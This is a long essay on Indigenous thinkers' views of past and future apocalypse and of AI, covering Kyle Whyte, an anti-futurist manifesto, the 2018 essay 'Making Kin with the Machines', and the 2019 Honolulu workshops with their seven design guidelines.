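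A population loss of 90 percent in the Americas is plausible because people there faced at least eight new diseases. The Black Death, a single disease, killed between 30 and 50 percent of Europeans. If each of eight diseases killed 30 percent of the people still alive, about 6 percent of the original population would be left (0.7^8).

The starting figure of 60.5 million is very uncertain. Koch and colleagues give a range of 44.8 to 78.2 million, but this covers only the middle half of their results. The estimates they used run from 1 to 20 million for Amazonia and from 0.9 to 18 million for North America, and they included all of them without judging their quality. The historian Sean Manning objects in Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025) that this kind of averaging gives too high a figure, because guesses can be too high by any amount but can't fall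 below zero. Scholars also disagree about whether people farmed large parts of Amazonia. The true number is high if they did and low if they didn't, so a figure in the middle is probably wrong.

These are good objections, but they cast more doubt on the total than on the percentage. A fall from 40 million to 6 million would still be a loss of 85 percent. A loss below half would require a starting population under 12 million, and the old estimates in that range relied on censuses that colonists took after the epidemics.

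DNA gives a partly independent check. *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* estimates that effective population size fell by an average of 90 percent, with falls ranging from 59 percent on the Pacific coast to over 99 percent among some Mexican groups. Geneticists infer effective population size from how closely related people are, and it follows the real headcount only loosely. Manning mentions another DNA study that found a loss of only about half, which would still make this one of the worst disasters in human history.

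Whyte blames colonialism, so the cause of the deaths matters to his argument. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes the most widely accepted explanation as Indigenous people's lack of inherited resistance to the new diseases. A rival view treats disease as one of several causes, along with war, killings, ruined infrastructure and falling birth rates. Koch and colleagues consider epidemics the main cause but add that slavery, war and famine made them deadlier. Colonists did not intend most of the infections, but they enslaved people and took their land during the epidemics.

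The Americas were also unstable before 1492. Archaeology's *Making History* reports that the Native population of what is now the United States had already fallen by at least 30 percent from its peak before 1150, as drought and warfare struck some regions. This doesn't weaken Whyte's argument, because he allows that some apocalypses may have happened before Europeans arrived.

The best figures for Whyte's argument come from a study of land loss that he co-wrote, Farrell, Burow and colleagues' *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*. According to the University of Michigan's *Loss of historical lands leaves Indigenous nations in US more vulnerable*, the team found that Indigenous nations in the United States have lost 98.9 percent of their historical land and that the land they hold now is more exposed to climate hazards. These findings support his view that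 colonization and climate danger are part of the same history.

### What changes if nobody survives

Whyte mentions that people increasingly discuss climate change as a possible cause of human extinction, but he says little about how his argument would apply to human extinction. The argument contains three claims, and not all of them apply.

One claim is that a world, in Aileen's sense of a homeland and a way of life, can end while its people survive, as happened to the Potawatomi who were moved to Kansas. This is true, but human extinction is a different kind of event. After the 90 percent loss described above, 6 million people were left, and their descendants now write novels and raise sturgeon. If the last 10 percent had died too, there would be no descendants, so losing that final tenth would have mattered far more than its share of the deaths suggests.

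Predicting future survival from past survival is also risky. In *After the End* (2026), a University of Oxford podcast, a Diné and Apache health researcher describes a teaching shared by Indigenous peoples everywhere, "we have always been here and we will always be here". The researcher treats it as a reason to work for future generations, which is an admirable commitment. But the teaching is weaker as a forecast because of the survivorship bias mentioned earlier. Many tribes no longer exist, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Beyond 'Trail of Tears'*.

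Another claim is that survivors know things that others need. The anthropologist William Lempert argues in *Generative Hope in the Postapocalyptic Present* (2018) that Indigenous futures offer "valuable insight into global challenges". Knowing how to rebuild is no use after extinction, but it could help beforehand, because a region that can feed itself when food deliveries stop makes a collapse less likely to end in extinction. However, Whyte quotes the Nishnaabeg writer Leanne Simpson, who says that the present changes are too fast for her people's stories and oral tradition to keep up. Whyte is also wary of the claim that others need survivors' knowledge, because it invites outsiders to treat Indigenous peoples as a resource for saving everyone else.

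The third claim is that talk of future catastrophe hides present harm. This could be as true of extinction as of any other disaster. But a warning can distract people and still be correct, so the claim gives us no reason to think the danger is smaller. The evidence is also limited. Whyte cites scholars who have studied films, books and scientific debates and shown that many apocalyptic stories skip over colonialism. To show that the stories make people neglect present harm, someone would have to study what audiences do afterwards. People can care about both present harm and future catastrophe. In *Survivance*, an interview, Rose O'Leary says that having survived one apocalypse doesn't mean taking the next one lightly, and that Indigenous people have been warning of climate catastrophe for hundreds of years.

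Whyte could reply that he is mainly concerned with who causes catastrophes and who gets to define them. Someone who counts only extinction as a catastrophe may accept any plan that prevents it, including a dam that floods the whole territory of one small nation. Whyte has documented cases in which green climate projects threaten Indigenous peoples much as oil projects do. If we blame "humanity" for a danger that particular governments and companies created, we will probably choose the wrong remedy.

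I think this is the best defense of the argument, and it works well for climate change, where we know who produced most of the emissions. It is less useful for asteroids. It also leaves the case for preventing extinction as strong as before, but adds conditions about who decides and who bears the burden.

Spiraling time arguably strengthens that case, because the conversation between ancestors and descendants requires both. A nation that has lost nearly all its land can still ask what its grandchildren will want, but after extinction there would be no grandchildren.

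### The anti-futurist manifesto

*Rethinking the Apocalypse* makes a much angrier argument from the idea of a past apocalypse. Indigenous Action posted this "Indigenous anti-futurist manifesto" in March 2020, at the start of the Covid lockdowns. It is unsigned, but the Social Science Research Council's citation library credits it to Klee Benally, the Diné author of *No Spiritual Surrender* (2023).

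The manifesto asks why people find it easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of colonialism. It answers that colonizers think of time as a line with an ending, and that this thinking is itself destructive. They imagined a perfect future and used it to justify destroying the people in the way. Indigenous histories, by contrast, tell of many worlds that ended and gave way to new ones. The end of the colonizers' world is therefore nothing to mourn: "Our world lives when their world ceases to exist."

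Whyte would agree with much of this, including the rejection of a single line from stability to crisis. But his projects bring settlers to the riverbank, while the manifesto makes no appeal to them. It rejects honoring treaties, pleading with anyone to stop global warming, and both the political left and the right. An addendum, written as if from the future, describes how attacks on power supplies, gas utilities and transport made settler colonialism impossible.

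Despite the word "anti-futurist", the manifesto does not mention Dillon or the artists who use Dillon's term. It attacks the colonizer's futurism, and it opens with a science fiction device, a "transmission from a future that will not happen". It differs from Indigenous futurisms on whether Indigenous people should be designing futures at all. The *Indigenous Futures Manifesto*, by the Indigenous storytellers' network Futuros Indígenas, takes the opposite position and calls the future "a territory to defend".

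One response, Political Theology Network's *The end of this world portends the birth of a new one*, reads Whyte and the manifesto together and is sympathetic to both. It uses "apocalypse" in the original Greek sense of a revelation, which exposes wrongs so that people can put them right. It ends with the hope, shared with Simpson, that an Indigenous resurgence could transform settler society too. This idea is attractive but closer to Whyte than to the manifesto, which does not aim to transform settler society.

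The response doesn't address the manifesto's practical problems. The two worlds share an atmosphere, so warming that ends one will not spare the other. Indigenous households also depend on the power grid, and in Rice's novel its failure starts the deaths on the reserve. Treaties are also still useful to the people who signed them, and someone who has given up on treaties can't make the argument that Norman Deschampe, a former president of the Minnesota Chippewa Tribe, made when mines and dams threatened wild rice in Minnesota. He argued that the treaties protect the living plants in his people's own waters, and that the government could not keep its promise by delivering sacks of grain.

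## The 2018 essay "Making Kin with the Machines"

Whyte's sturgeon project depends on relationships between particular people and a particular fish. In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Lewis, Arista and colleagues asked whether people could have that kind of relationship with AI.

Jason Edward Lewis wrote the essay with the Hawaiian historian Noelani Arista, the Plains Cree performance artist Archer Pechawis, and Suzanne Kite, an Oglala Lakota artist who was then his doctoral student. In The Good Robot's interview *Jason Edward Lewis on Indigenous Work in AI* (2022), Lewis recalls that he and Kite had been reading about kinship with nonhumans when Arista approached him about an essay competition. The competition drew more than 260 entrants, and theirs was one of ten essays to win $10,000, according to MIT News' *Reveling in a complex, unknowable future*. In 2026 the magazine Chronogram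 described the essay as widely considered the founding text of the field now called "Indigenous AI".

The authors share an introduction and a conclusion. In between, Arista, Pechawis and Kite each write a first-person section drawing on their own people's teachings. The authors propose a "circle of relationships" that includes network daemons (programs that run in the background), robot dogs and, eventually, machines as intelligent as people. They want humans to treat them "respectfully and reciprocally" and to stop thinking of them as mere tools or slaves.

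### The manifesto they answered

The competition invited replies to "Resisting Reduction", a manifesto by Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, which appears in his blog post *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*. Ito attacks belief in the Singularity, a predicted moment when AI overtakes humans and transforms everything. He considers this belief a religion for people who have had great success with computers and now think the whole world is computable. He proposes "extended intelligence" instead, in which humans and machines are parts of larger systems that nobody fully understands, and designers aim for "Humility over Control".

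Lewis and colleagues agree with much of this but object that Ito leaves humans at the center. They call the priority on human flourishing a "stubborn Enlightenment conceit". Their main evidence is Ito's praise for the engineers' institute that made human well-being the goal of AI.

The charge is partly unfair. The phrase "human flourishing" doesn't appear in the version on Ito's site, although it does appear in the announcement of the journal issue, MIT Media Lab's *JoDS Issue 3*. Ito defines flourishing as a system's "vigor and health" and ends by hoping that people can flourish in harmony with nature. Ito praises the engineers for choosing well-being over economic impact and does not compare human well-being with anyone else's.

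But "Making Kin with the Machines" points out that Ito writes at length about how to design systems that include machines without discussing what people might owe those machines.

### Arista: AI as land

Arista starts with a Hawaiian story. Wākea, the sky, and his daughter Hoʻohōkūikalani, who made the stars, had a stillborn child, Hāloa. Kalo, or taro, the main food of the Hawaiian people, grew from the child's buried body. A second child took his elder brother's name. Taro is therefore family, and Hawaiians still avoid arguing at meals when poi, which is pounded taro, is on the table.

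Arista suggests renaming AI "ʻĀIna", a pun on ʻāina, the Hawaiian word for land. People would then treat AI as they treat whatever feeds and supports them.

Two further ideas, pono and mana, explain what this would involve. Pono means correctness, balance and benefit, and Arista describes it as a measure that includes the health of land and people together. It would make little sense to call an AI system pono if it benefited its user but harmed the neighbors and drained the local stream. Mana is power, life force or prestige, and it passes between those in a relationship. Arista writes that people now imagine AI as a tool or slave that increases the mana and wealth of its developers. She thinks this one-sided arrangement upsets the balance among humans as well as between humans and AI.

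She also describes teaching the public about aloha, which tourists know as a word for love, hello and goodbye. In 2015 she began posting one word a day to a Facebook group. The short definitions were too thin, so she added songs, chants and recordings, imagining that she was "training a virtual audience", and asked people to correct her mistakes. She offers this two-way teaching as a model for dealing with AI. Anyone who tries to give an AI system a Hawaiian value by typing its definition into a prompt will also find that the definition is too thin.

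Arista's pun, ʻĀIna, is the weak point because it gives AI the land's name before AI has earned it, whereas taro earned its place by feeding people for many generations. The name works better as a standard for builders to meet. By that standard, a system that helps a village grow food could deserve the name, but one that watches the village for the police could not.

### Pechawis: the dinner party

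Pechawis sets his part of the essay in an imagined future where machines are conscious and can mix with people. He begins with Plains Cree grammar, which sorts everything into animate and inanimate in ways that can surprise an English speaker. A record player is animate, but a record, a radio and a television set are not. Certain toys are inanimate until a child plays with them. Neither category is better, and things of both kinds have a place in wahkohtowin, the circle of kinship, so grammar can't settle whether AI is kin.

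Early in 2018, Pechawis and his wife gave a dinner for mostly Native friends from several nations, and he raised the idea of accepting AIs as kin. Most guests opposed it, some so vehemently that it surprised him. One later explained by email that AI had already been promoted as "exploitative, capitalist technology".

Pechawis also asked Keith Goulet, a keeper of Cree knowledge and language on whom he relies throughout, about AI. Goulet first considered what to call an AI. A younger one would be *nisîmis*, "my younger brother or sister", and an older one could be *nimis*, "my older sister". Asked whether he would accept an AI into his own circle, Goulet answered "yes, but with a proviso", explaining that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild. He added that many Cree people would flatly refuse to accept one, and Pechawis agrees.

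Pechawis deserves credit for reporting all this. Most of the guests said no to the essay's central proposal. A dinner party is a tiny sample, but it is the essay's only evidence of how a group of other Indigenous people reacted to the idea.

Pechawis still believes that Cree understanding makes the machines kin. But he fears "anonymous hyper-intelligences working for governments and corporations", acting on the same values that led to genocide against Indigenous people and to environmental collapse. They would repeat their creators' mistakes with greater consequences and even less accountability to the public. His fear is not of a rogue machine like Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. An AI that did exactly what its owner wanted could cause this harm, so making AI more obedient would not reassure him.

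As one remedy, he suggests that Indigenous developers could write programming languages grounded in Cree or other Indigenous thought. He admits that they could build only a tiny fraction of the world's AI, because Indigenous people make up about 5 percent of Canada's population and 2 percent of the United States'. He therefore also proposes hospitality toward self-aware AIs that are curious about people. These AIs could learn an Indigenous language, which he thinks would be trivial for them, and hosts might even invite some of them to ceremonies.

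The hospitality Pechawis proposes would probably not reach the kind of AI he fears, one that runs a secret military program, because its owners would be the least likely to let it visit. If one did visit and learn Cree, its owners could use the language for their own purposes. Pechawis doesn't explain how understanding a culture would change what a machine does when its owners want something else.

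### Kite: stones and mines

Kite asks how people can form relationships with AI if their worldview leaves out nonhuman beings. In the Lakota worldview, which includes them, breath and spirit come from a powerful entity called Tákuškaŋškaŋ. No being can give itself a spirit, and humans cannot make one, although they can draw out the spirits in other things and even bribe them. In many science fiction stories, a machine wakes up by itself or a scientist brings it to life like a god. Kite instead asks whether machines already contain spirits.

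Her central term is wakȟáŋ, which people often translate as "sacred" and which she explains as "that which cannot be understood". She quotes George Sword, an Oglala holy man, who called it the basis of kinship among humans and between humans and nonhumans.

To show how relationships should work, Kite describes the huŋká, a ceremony in which two people become relatives. According to the ethnographer she quotes, anyone who wants to go through it should first consider whether he can provide the feasts, then give away all his possessions and ask his family and friends to give on his behalf. Kite thinks the reciprocity the ceremony teaches applies to every relationship, not only those between people.

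Her grandfather, Standing Cloud, spoke of the stones in his hand as ancestors who would speak through him. She argues that because AI consists of code and materials from the earth, anyone who forms a relationship with AI also forms one with "the mines and the stones". Because people took those materials without regard for any relationship, she concludes that relations with AI are relations with exploited resources. Approaching these relations ethically means reconsidering every component of AI, back to the mine.

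In a 2019 talk with Lewis, reported in Garcia's *There Is No "Artificial" Intelligence*, Kite said that people who build AI in a completely good way from the ground up need not worry about a murderous cyborg. That is too optimistic, because engineers who mean well and use responsibly mined metals can still train a system that pursues something nobody intended, like the video recommender described earlier.

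### Who can be kin

"Making Kin with the Machines" offers several ways to think about a machine as ordinary as a spam filter. Arista would ask whether it supports people and land, and who gains mana from it. Pechawis would give it a place in the circle, as he would a television, but he reserves invitations to ceremonies for self-aware machines. He leaves open whether a machine gains a spirit when it becomes self-aware or already has one. In Kite's part, the computer running the filter may already have a spirit, and whether it does was not up to the people who built it.

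Kite offers one test for who can enter a relationship, "that which has interiority", meaning something like a mind or soul. In the Lakota sources she cites, the beings that pass include animals, rocks, weather and weapons. But a few paragraphs later she writes, "I am not making an argument about which entities qualify as relations," and says that Lakota thought makes the question irrelevant.

The idea that Indigenous thought regards AI as kin oversimplifies even this one essay. Its joint conclusion also leaves the question of machine consciousness unsettled. It opens with the toy robot's line in "Mr. Gizmo" about having always been conscious, which implies that nobody needs to make machines conscious. The authors then write that humanity is a long way from making intelligent machines and "even further" from making conscious ones.

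### Whether "everything is animate" tells us how to treat AI

The introduction moves from the general claim that kinship extends to animals, rocks and wind to the particular claim that people must work out where AI fits. If the general claim is true, it covers AI, but it also covers doorbells and landmines, so it can't be the reason to treat a chatbot differently from a doorbell.

Not all Indigenous peoples share the general claim either. Lewis said on The Good Robot podcast that in Kite's tradition "all stones are capable of speaking, but only some will speak to you", while in other traditions stones are part of the world but not really relations.

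Lewis explained in the same interview that much depends on protocol, including a community's stories about earlier conversations with nonhuman beings. People who have fished one river for centuries have many such stories, but nobody has them about large language models, which are only a few years old. If AI is animate, people have a reason to look for the right way to behave toward it and can't dismiss it as "only a thing", but they still have to find out what the right way is. Pawlick-Potts (2021), in *Can We Make Kin With the Machines*, asks the more useful question of what role AI should play as a participant in society.

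That role might not be friendly. In *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence*, Sapignoli and Hudson (2026) describe a Māori group, Angitū, that drafted part of a haka about AI with ChatGPT and performed it at a national festival in 2025. The group's leader, Pere Wihongi, called AI a taonga (treasure) or perhaps a taniwha, a powerful being that can protect people or harm them. Pechawis hopes for relationships with AI based on love, but a community that saw AI as a taniwha could fully accept it as a being and still warn children to keep away from it.

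Sapignoli and Hudson also warn against presenting Indigenous peoples solely as an alternative to everyone else's technology, because this makes them seem exotic and hides how much they already borrow and adapt. The 2018 essay comes close to doing so when it calls Indigenous ways of knowing "much better at respectfully accommodating the non-human".

Kite's argument about stones gives more definite guidance than the general claim. It implies that a company should find out where its metals were mined, who lives there and what the mine did to them. But the same reasoning applies to a hard drive full of holiday photos. A company can also move an AI model to new chips overnight. This replaces every stone but leaves the program the same, so it is hard to see how respect for the stones could amount to a relationship with the AI.

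The argument about hardware is the most practical part of the essay, and people who don't believe in spirits can accept it if they care about miners and rivers. Acting on it is difficult. Chronogram reports that three business students at the Bard College center Kite now directs are researching the environmental impact of AI and data storage, which has proved very hard to calculate.

### Tools and slaves

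Arista objects to the image of AI as a tool or slave because of who profits from it. In the joint conclusion, Lewis and colleagues add a moral objection. They recall that their own peoples were once declared non-human by scientists and preachers, and write that making slaves of the "human-like" debases every human relationship it touches, including those of the supposed master.

This objection does not depend on machines having feelings. A man who spends all day shouting at a servile voice assistant might come home and shout at his children. But the objection draws on the history of people enslaving other people. Experiments would be needed to show whether commanding a machine has the same effect, and the essay cites none.

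Kite goes further, writing that no entity is safe from enslavement as long as people's worldview lets them enslave "even a single object". Taken literally, this would count against owning any object at all. She also quotes the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr.: "Any damn fool can treat a living thing as if it were a machine." Deloria is criticizing how people treat living things, and he assumes that we already know which things are machines.

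According to Garcia, Lewis raised a different worry in the 2019 talk, that calling AI artificial, or a tool, lets the people who make and use it hand their responsibility to the machine. This seems backwards for tools. When a ladder collapses, people blame the manufacturer or whoever put it up badly, not the ladder. A company would find it easier to shift the blame onto an AI that everyone regarded as kin. Lewis makes a stronger point when he asks what sort of engineering lets people build things that lives depend on without really understanding how they work.

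Lewis is willing to call AI a tool. In 2022 he told The Good Robot podcast that AI technologies are "incredibly powerful tools" that Indigenous people should adapt and eventually build for themselves.

### Whether kin must be conscious or give something back

Many philosophers think that what we owe a being depends on whether it can feel. One advantage of the essay's approach is that people can start treating machines well before that question is settled. But if an AI could suffer, tormenting it would be wrong even if the dinner guests refused to count it as kin, just as Migizi's relatives were wrong to shut their doors in Pyle's story. Kite's view handles this case best because it does not make the standing of nonhumans depend on anyone's acceptance. If AI feels nothing, the opposite risk is that people will give a machine time and care that their human relatives needed.

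Reciprocity is a harder condition for AI to meet. *No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility* (Carlson and Worrell, 2026) describes how researchers at Macquarie University used surveys and yarning circles, which are group conversations, to ask Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people about AI. The researchers showed participants a picture of an older Indigenous man in high-tech gear and asked whether an "AI Elder" could be useful, for example for reconnecting with culture. Participants responded bluntly, wanting to know who this Elder would speak for and answer to.

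Carlson and Worrell conclude that AI cannot carry obligations or stand in relationship to a community as Elders do. Their full report, quoted in *Been briefed* (elliottbledsoe.wtf, 2026), finds that AI conflicts with "Indigenous relational values grounded in kinship, responsibility, and accountability". The participants did not reject AI outright, and one worried most about being left behind.

Carlson and Worrell don't mention the 2018 essay, and an Elder has far more responsibility than most relatives. A newborn is kin without having any obligations. Taro can't make promises, but it feeds the people who tend it. If that is enough to make it kin, some AI systems might qualify too. Lewis described Hawaiians who look after traditional fishponds and want software to count the fish. He hoped that such systems could belong to the community and keep its data local.

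The bigger obstacle is ownership. The company that runs a chatbot can change its behavior, raise its price or switch it off, regardless of what the people who consider it family have given it. No one can remotely alter taro to make it feed someone else. The relationship these people have with the chatbot is partly with the company, which never promised to be a good relative. The participants' question about who an AI Elder would answer to is relevant here, as is the dinner guest's email.

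Inspired by the essay, the collective Gesturing Towards Decolonial Futures (GTDF) has tried to make a chatbot kin. The group named ChatGPT "Aiden" and recognized it as a member, according to a text written in Aiden's voice. Someone who becomes a relative through the huŋká gives away everything they own, whereas a group can name a chatbot without giving anything up.

In the later *Handdreamers' Role in the Reforming of the Pupil*, Kite stands by the 2018 argument and says that "computers are just melted stones". But she warns that outsiders can't cherry-pick Indigenous ideas and leave behind the responsibilities and sovereignty that come with them. She writes that Indigenous communities' connections with nonhuman beings rest on "millennia of covenants".

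A covenant requires both sides to agree, and it is hard to know how much an AI's agreement means when a company has trained it to be agreeable. Kite told Chronogram in March 2026 that "we're just at the beginning" of working out what an ethical computer system would be, and that people should ask Indigenous communities what kind of AI they want. Lewis recalls that the four authors already knew while writing the essay that other people had to join the conversation. The Honolulu workshops followed in 2019.

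## The 2019 Honolulu workshops and their design guidelines

At the Honolulu workshops, a larger group took up the essay's question of what relationship Indigenous people should have with AI. The first workshop, on March 1 and 2, 2019, was a brainstorm. The second, which began on May 26, was a writing residency. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group describes the procedure in the resulting position paper, in enough detail for others to try it.

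### Who came and who paid

Lewis, Abdilla and ʻŌiwi Parker Jones, a Hawaiian researcher at Oxford, spent a year planning the first workshop and looking for people to invite. They considered each person's profession, community work, gender, home region and career stage. They wanted a mix of elders and beginners, and many artists, since artists are used to imagining things that don't exist yet. Thirty-five people accepted, including a neuroscientist, a lawyer, a muralist and several software developers.

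The organizers deliberately invited mostly Indigenous participants. They wanted an internal conversation first, because Indigenous voices tend to get lost in global policy debates and outsiders tend to cherry-pick Indigenous ideas. They chose Honolulu partly because it lies between North America, Australia and New Zealand, so the long flights didn't all fall to one group.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) was the workshops' main funder, through its AI & Society program. A Canadian research council, Abdilla's consultancy and Lewis's research group added money, and the University of Hawaiʻi lent rooms. Facebook also supported the CIFAR program, though in the position paper the Māori linguist Hēmi Whaanga uses the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy harvested millions of Facebook profiles, as an example of modern colonialism.

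### The two-day brainstorm

Before the workshop, the organizers asked everyone to write about their interest in AI. Melanie Cheung, a Māori neuroscientist, asked whether the money going into AI research would do more good if spent on Indigenous health or the environment.

| Time | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Opening ceremony and introductions | Review of the first day, then small groups from 9:30 |
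| 11:00 | Protecting cultural knowledge, first session | Small groups continue until lunch |
| 1:30 | Futuring exercise | Groups share their results |
| 2:30 | Discussion of the question sent in advance | Sharing continues |
| 3:30 | Break, then sorting the notes from 4:00 | Next steps |
| 5:00 | Protecting cultural knowledge, second session | Protecting cultural knowledge, third session |
| Evening | Dinner and a public event | Dinner |

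Ty Tengan and two assistants opened the first day with an ʻawa ceremony, in which people share a drink made from kava root. The organizers wanted the ceremony to connect the conversation to the place and remind people of their obligations to their communities. On the second morning, the Hawaiian teacher Kekuhi Kealiʻikanakaʻoleohaililani taught everyone a chant to clear their minds. Someone running a similar workshop in Winnipeg should ask the local nations how to open it instead of borrowing the ʻawa ceremony.

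The privacy sessions addressed many participants' worry that outsiders would misuse any traditional knowledge they brought up. Caroline Running Wolf, who is Crow, later told Davidson (2020), writing for CIFAR, that data for Indigenous communities includes "the sacred stories and voices of our ancestors". The group agreed to keep its audio recordings internal and to have everyone review the position paper before publication, so that knowledge meant only for the participants stayed with them. This is a good rule, but it relies on somebody in the room recognizing what should stay private, and a relative at home who would have objected gets no chance to do so.

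For the futuring exercise, participants split into five groups for an hour. Michelle Lee Brown wrote the prompt, asking them to picture their community gathering 50 to 100 years from now and using an object or a being in its relations with AI. Each group had to work out what this object or being was, what it was made of, how people would engage with it, and how it connected to their past and present.

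A few days earlier, Brown had posted a design that fits this prompt, a biotech eel that swims off the Basque coast and gathers information from plankton and fish. It then slides into the arm of the person it works with, passes on what it has learned and feeds on that person's nutrients. Its casing is made of kelp and the mineral remains of the person's ancestor, and it eventually decays. Brown admits that some observers may find this horrific. But asking what a device is made of forces people to think about where its materials come from and end up, which they can easily avoid when they imagine an app.

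### From notes to five themes

Next, participants wrote down their ideas without sorting them. The list has about two dozen entries, including "AI doesn't have to be a person" and a worry that elders may end up talking only to machines. Participants then grouped the entries into seven clusters: ethics, purpose, the ideas about reality that are built into systems, access and power, governance, prototypes, and "AI as…", which covered AI as medicine, archive and helper.

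On the second day, seven small groups discussed the clusters, and the participants condensed them into five themes:

- **Hardware and software sovereignty:** controlling the AI systems a community relies on, so that it can trust them.
- **How to build anything ethically:** designing systems that reflect ideas about kinship with non-humans.
- **Language, landscape and culture:** building in respect for particular territories, so that AI helps people care for land.
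- **Art practice as value practice:** using art to show developers what Indigenous values would look like in a system.
- **AI as skabe:** treating AI as a helper, with care on both sides.

The group reported no rule, such as a vote, for merging clusters. "Access and power", which included resistance to oppression, lost its own heading, while "helper", originally one entry in a cluster, became a theme. Another group could derive different themes from the same notes, so anyone repeating the exercise should record the reason for each merger.

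Two artists, Sergio Garzon and Kūpono Duncan, drew what they heard as people talked, which gave everyone shared images to refer to. One of Garzon's pictures shows "holographic aunties", who would help pass knowledge on to children.

### The writing residency

Thirteen people came back for the residency, which took place in two private houses in Honolulu. The position paper describes it as eight days long, although the printed timetable covers seven. On most days they wrote from nine to four, spent an hour reviewing each other's work and ate dinner together. On Wednesday they stopped at noon for an outing.

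The workshop participants worked in three groups. One built a prototype of Hua Kiʻi, a Hawaiian language app. Another wrote speculative pieces, including Kite's chapter on building computers by a Lakota method. The third wrote background essays and organized the position paper. By the end, the participants had rough drafts of most of the position paper.

### AI as a ceremonial helper

"Skabe" is short for *oshkaabewis*, the Anishinaabe word for a person who helps at a ceremony. The workshop notes describe this helper as unobtrusive but respected. Nine days after the first workshop, the Anishinaabe artist Scott Benesiinaabandan went further in his post *What does the future look like for AI?*, calling the helper the most important person in a ceremony.

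The working group presents the skabe as a middle ground between the artificial slaves of *Blade Runner* and the machine tyrants of *Terminator*. Benesiinaabandan suggests that a skabe could search old texts and the internet to help people learn Anishinaabemowin, the Anishinaabe language, in their own dialect, or analyze maps and drone footage to protect fish stocks and forests. He finds drone AI scary because armies and companies drive most of it, but he thinks Indigenous nations could use it to defend their territory.

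Thinking of the software as a ceremonial helper sets a standard for whom it should serve, though a programmer could build all of this without that idea. A commercial assistant serves its user within limits set by the company that owns it, whereas a helper at a ceremony serves everyone there. Software that tracked fish on this model would work for the whole community, and it might refuse to tell one family where to find the last fish.

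A helper also has a more modest role than the "AI Elder" that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people bluntly questioned, because a helper does not have to speak for a culture.

Lewis writes that people would have obligations to the AI in return, but he doesn't list any. A person who helps at a ceremony can refuse the job. If an AI system can't, its role may be no different from that of the slave in the film, even if people call it a "helper".

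### The seven guidelines

The guidelines are the closest the position paper comes to summarizing what participants thought. They are for anyone who wants to develop AI with Indigenous communities, and the group does not rank them. It also sets no tests for them, so the last column of the table below suggests what someone could check.

| Guideline | What a developer would have to do | Can someone check it? |
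|---|---|---|
| 1. Locality | Design the system with a particular community, so that it helps care for that community and also connects to global concerns | Partly. The community can confirm that it was a real partner, but the global connection is too vague to test |
| 2. Relationality and reciprocity | Build in how humans and non-humans depend on each other, and let the community decide the AI's place among its relations | Mostly not |
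| 3. Responsibility, relevance and accountability | Give the community relevant support and answer to it before anyone else | Yes, if a contract lets the community change or stop the system |
| 4. Governance from Indigenous protocols | Base the rules for the use, role and rights of AI on protocol, adapting old protocols or developing new ones | Partly. Anyone can read the rules, but only people who know the protocols can judge the fit |
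| 5. The cultural nature of computing | Recognize one's own cultural assumptions and make room for other people's | Hardly. A developer can produce a plan but can't prove self-awareness |
| 6. Ethical design of the extended stack | Evaluate all the hardware and software, from the mine to disposal, and do no harm | In principle, by tracing the supply chain |
| 7. Data sovereignty | Let the community control how others collect, analyze, share and use its data | Largely, through consent records, licenses and access logs |

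Suppose a company builds a health chatbot for a Cree community. The community can quickly find out whether it can switch the chatbot off and whether it can withdraw its records. Data sovereignty is harder to maintain once the company has trained a model on those records, because deleting a file is much easier than removing its influence from the model.

The second guideline is the hardest to turn into a test because the group wants systems designed to "understand" relationships. A tester could check whether a tool for planning water use included all the fish, plants and people that depend on a river, but a complete list wouldn't prove that the tool understood the relationships among them.

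Cheung's laboratory work shows that the fourth guideline can be practical. Māori custom treats the brain as sacred and restricts contact with its tissue. Cheung, who grows cells from the brains of people who have died, worked with Māori elders to develop customary practices for use in the laboratory's methods. The position paper presents this research as a model for combining traditional teachings with new science.

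The guidelines are not ranked, so they don't help when two of them conflict. For example, a community might want a language app on ordinary phones this year, while it can still reach its last fluent speakers. The app would be relevant to the community, but the phones would contain metals from mines that do some harm. The guidelines also don't specify who decides when a community is divided, which was also the problem with *Trail of Lightning*.

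The working group labeled the 2020 list "v.1" and expected people to revise it, so it would be unfair to treat it as a finished standard. Brown, Whaanga and Lewis (2023) explain in *Relation-Oriented AI* that they avoided the words "declaration" and "manifesto" because they see the guidelines as the start of a larger conversation. However, the version they printed in 2023 is almost identical to the 2020 text.

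### What the method can and can't find out

The organizers chose people for their interest in how Indigenous culture and advanced technology interact. This suited the design work, but it makes the workshops a poor guide to what Indigenous communities think of AI. People who want nothing to do with AI were unlikely to come, and the main question assumes that there should be some relationship with it. None of the five themes is refusal, although most of the guests at Pechawis's dinner party had opposed accepting AI as kin.

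The working group warned that its members don't speak for any nation, and it published their biographies so that readers could see who took part and remember that many others didn't. The communities named in the biographies are nearly all in wealthy English-speaking countries, and none is in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

The group shrank further for the residency. Abdilla, Megan Kelleher and Tyson Yunkaporta attended the first workshop, but none of them is listed for the second, where most of the drafting took place. Two years later, all three publicly rejected the idea that algorithms are kin. The position paper might have been more skeptical if they had attended the residency, although the participants had agreed that everyone would review it before publication.

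Later gatherings in New Zealand suggest some improvements. Sapignoli and Hudson describe three meetings about AI in 2020. People in a campus meeting room discussed risks and benefits, while those restoring a carved post or sharing kava asked deeper questions, such as where AI came from and whether any gods were associated with it. There were only three meetings, so the difference could easily be due to who came, but trying more than one setting takes little effort. A two-day Māori meeting at the University of Waikato in 2022 drew about 80 people, including community and tribal members as well as researchers.

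### What later work did with the guidelines

The most serious attempt to build on the guidelines came from Abdilla's side of the project, which ran an online "incubator" for Aboriginal researchers and practitioners in March 2021. *Out of the Black Box* (Abdilla, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) calls the Honolulu work a good ethical starting point that lacks the detail software engineers need. It also rejects the Honolulu work's most famous idea, arguing that an algorithm has no more agency than a toaster and is an automated way of expressing an opinion, so responsibility lies with whoever wrote it.

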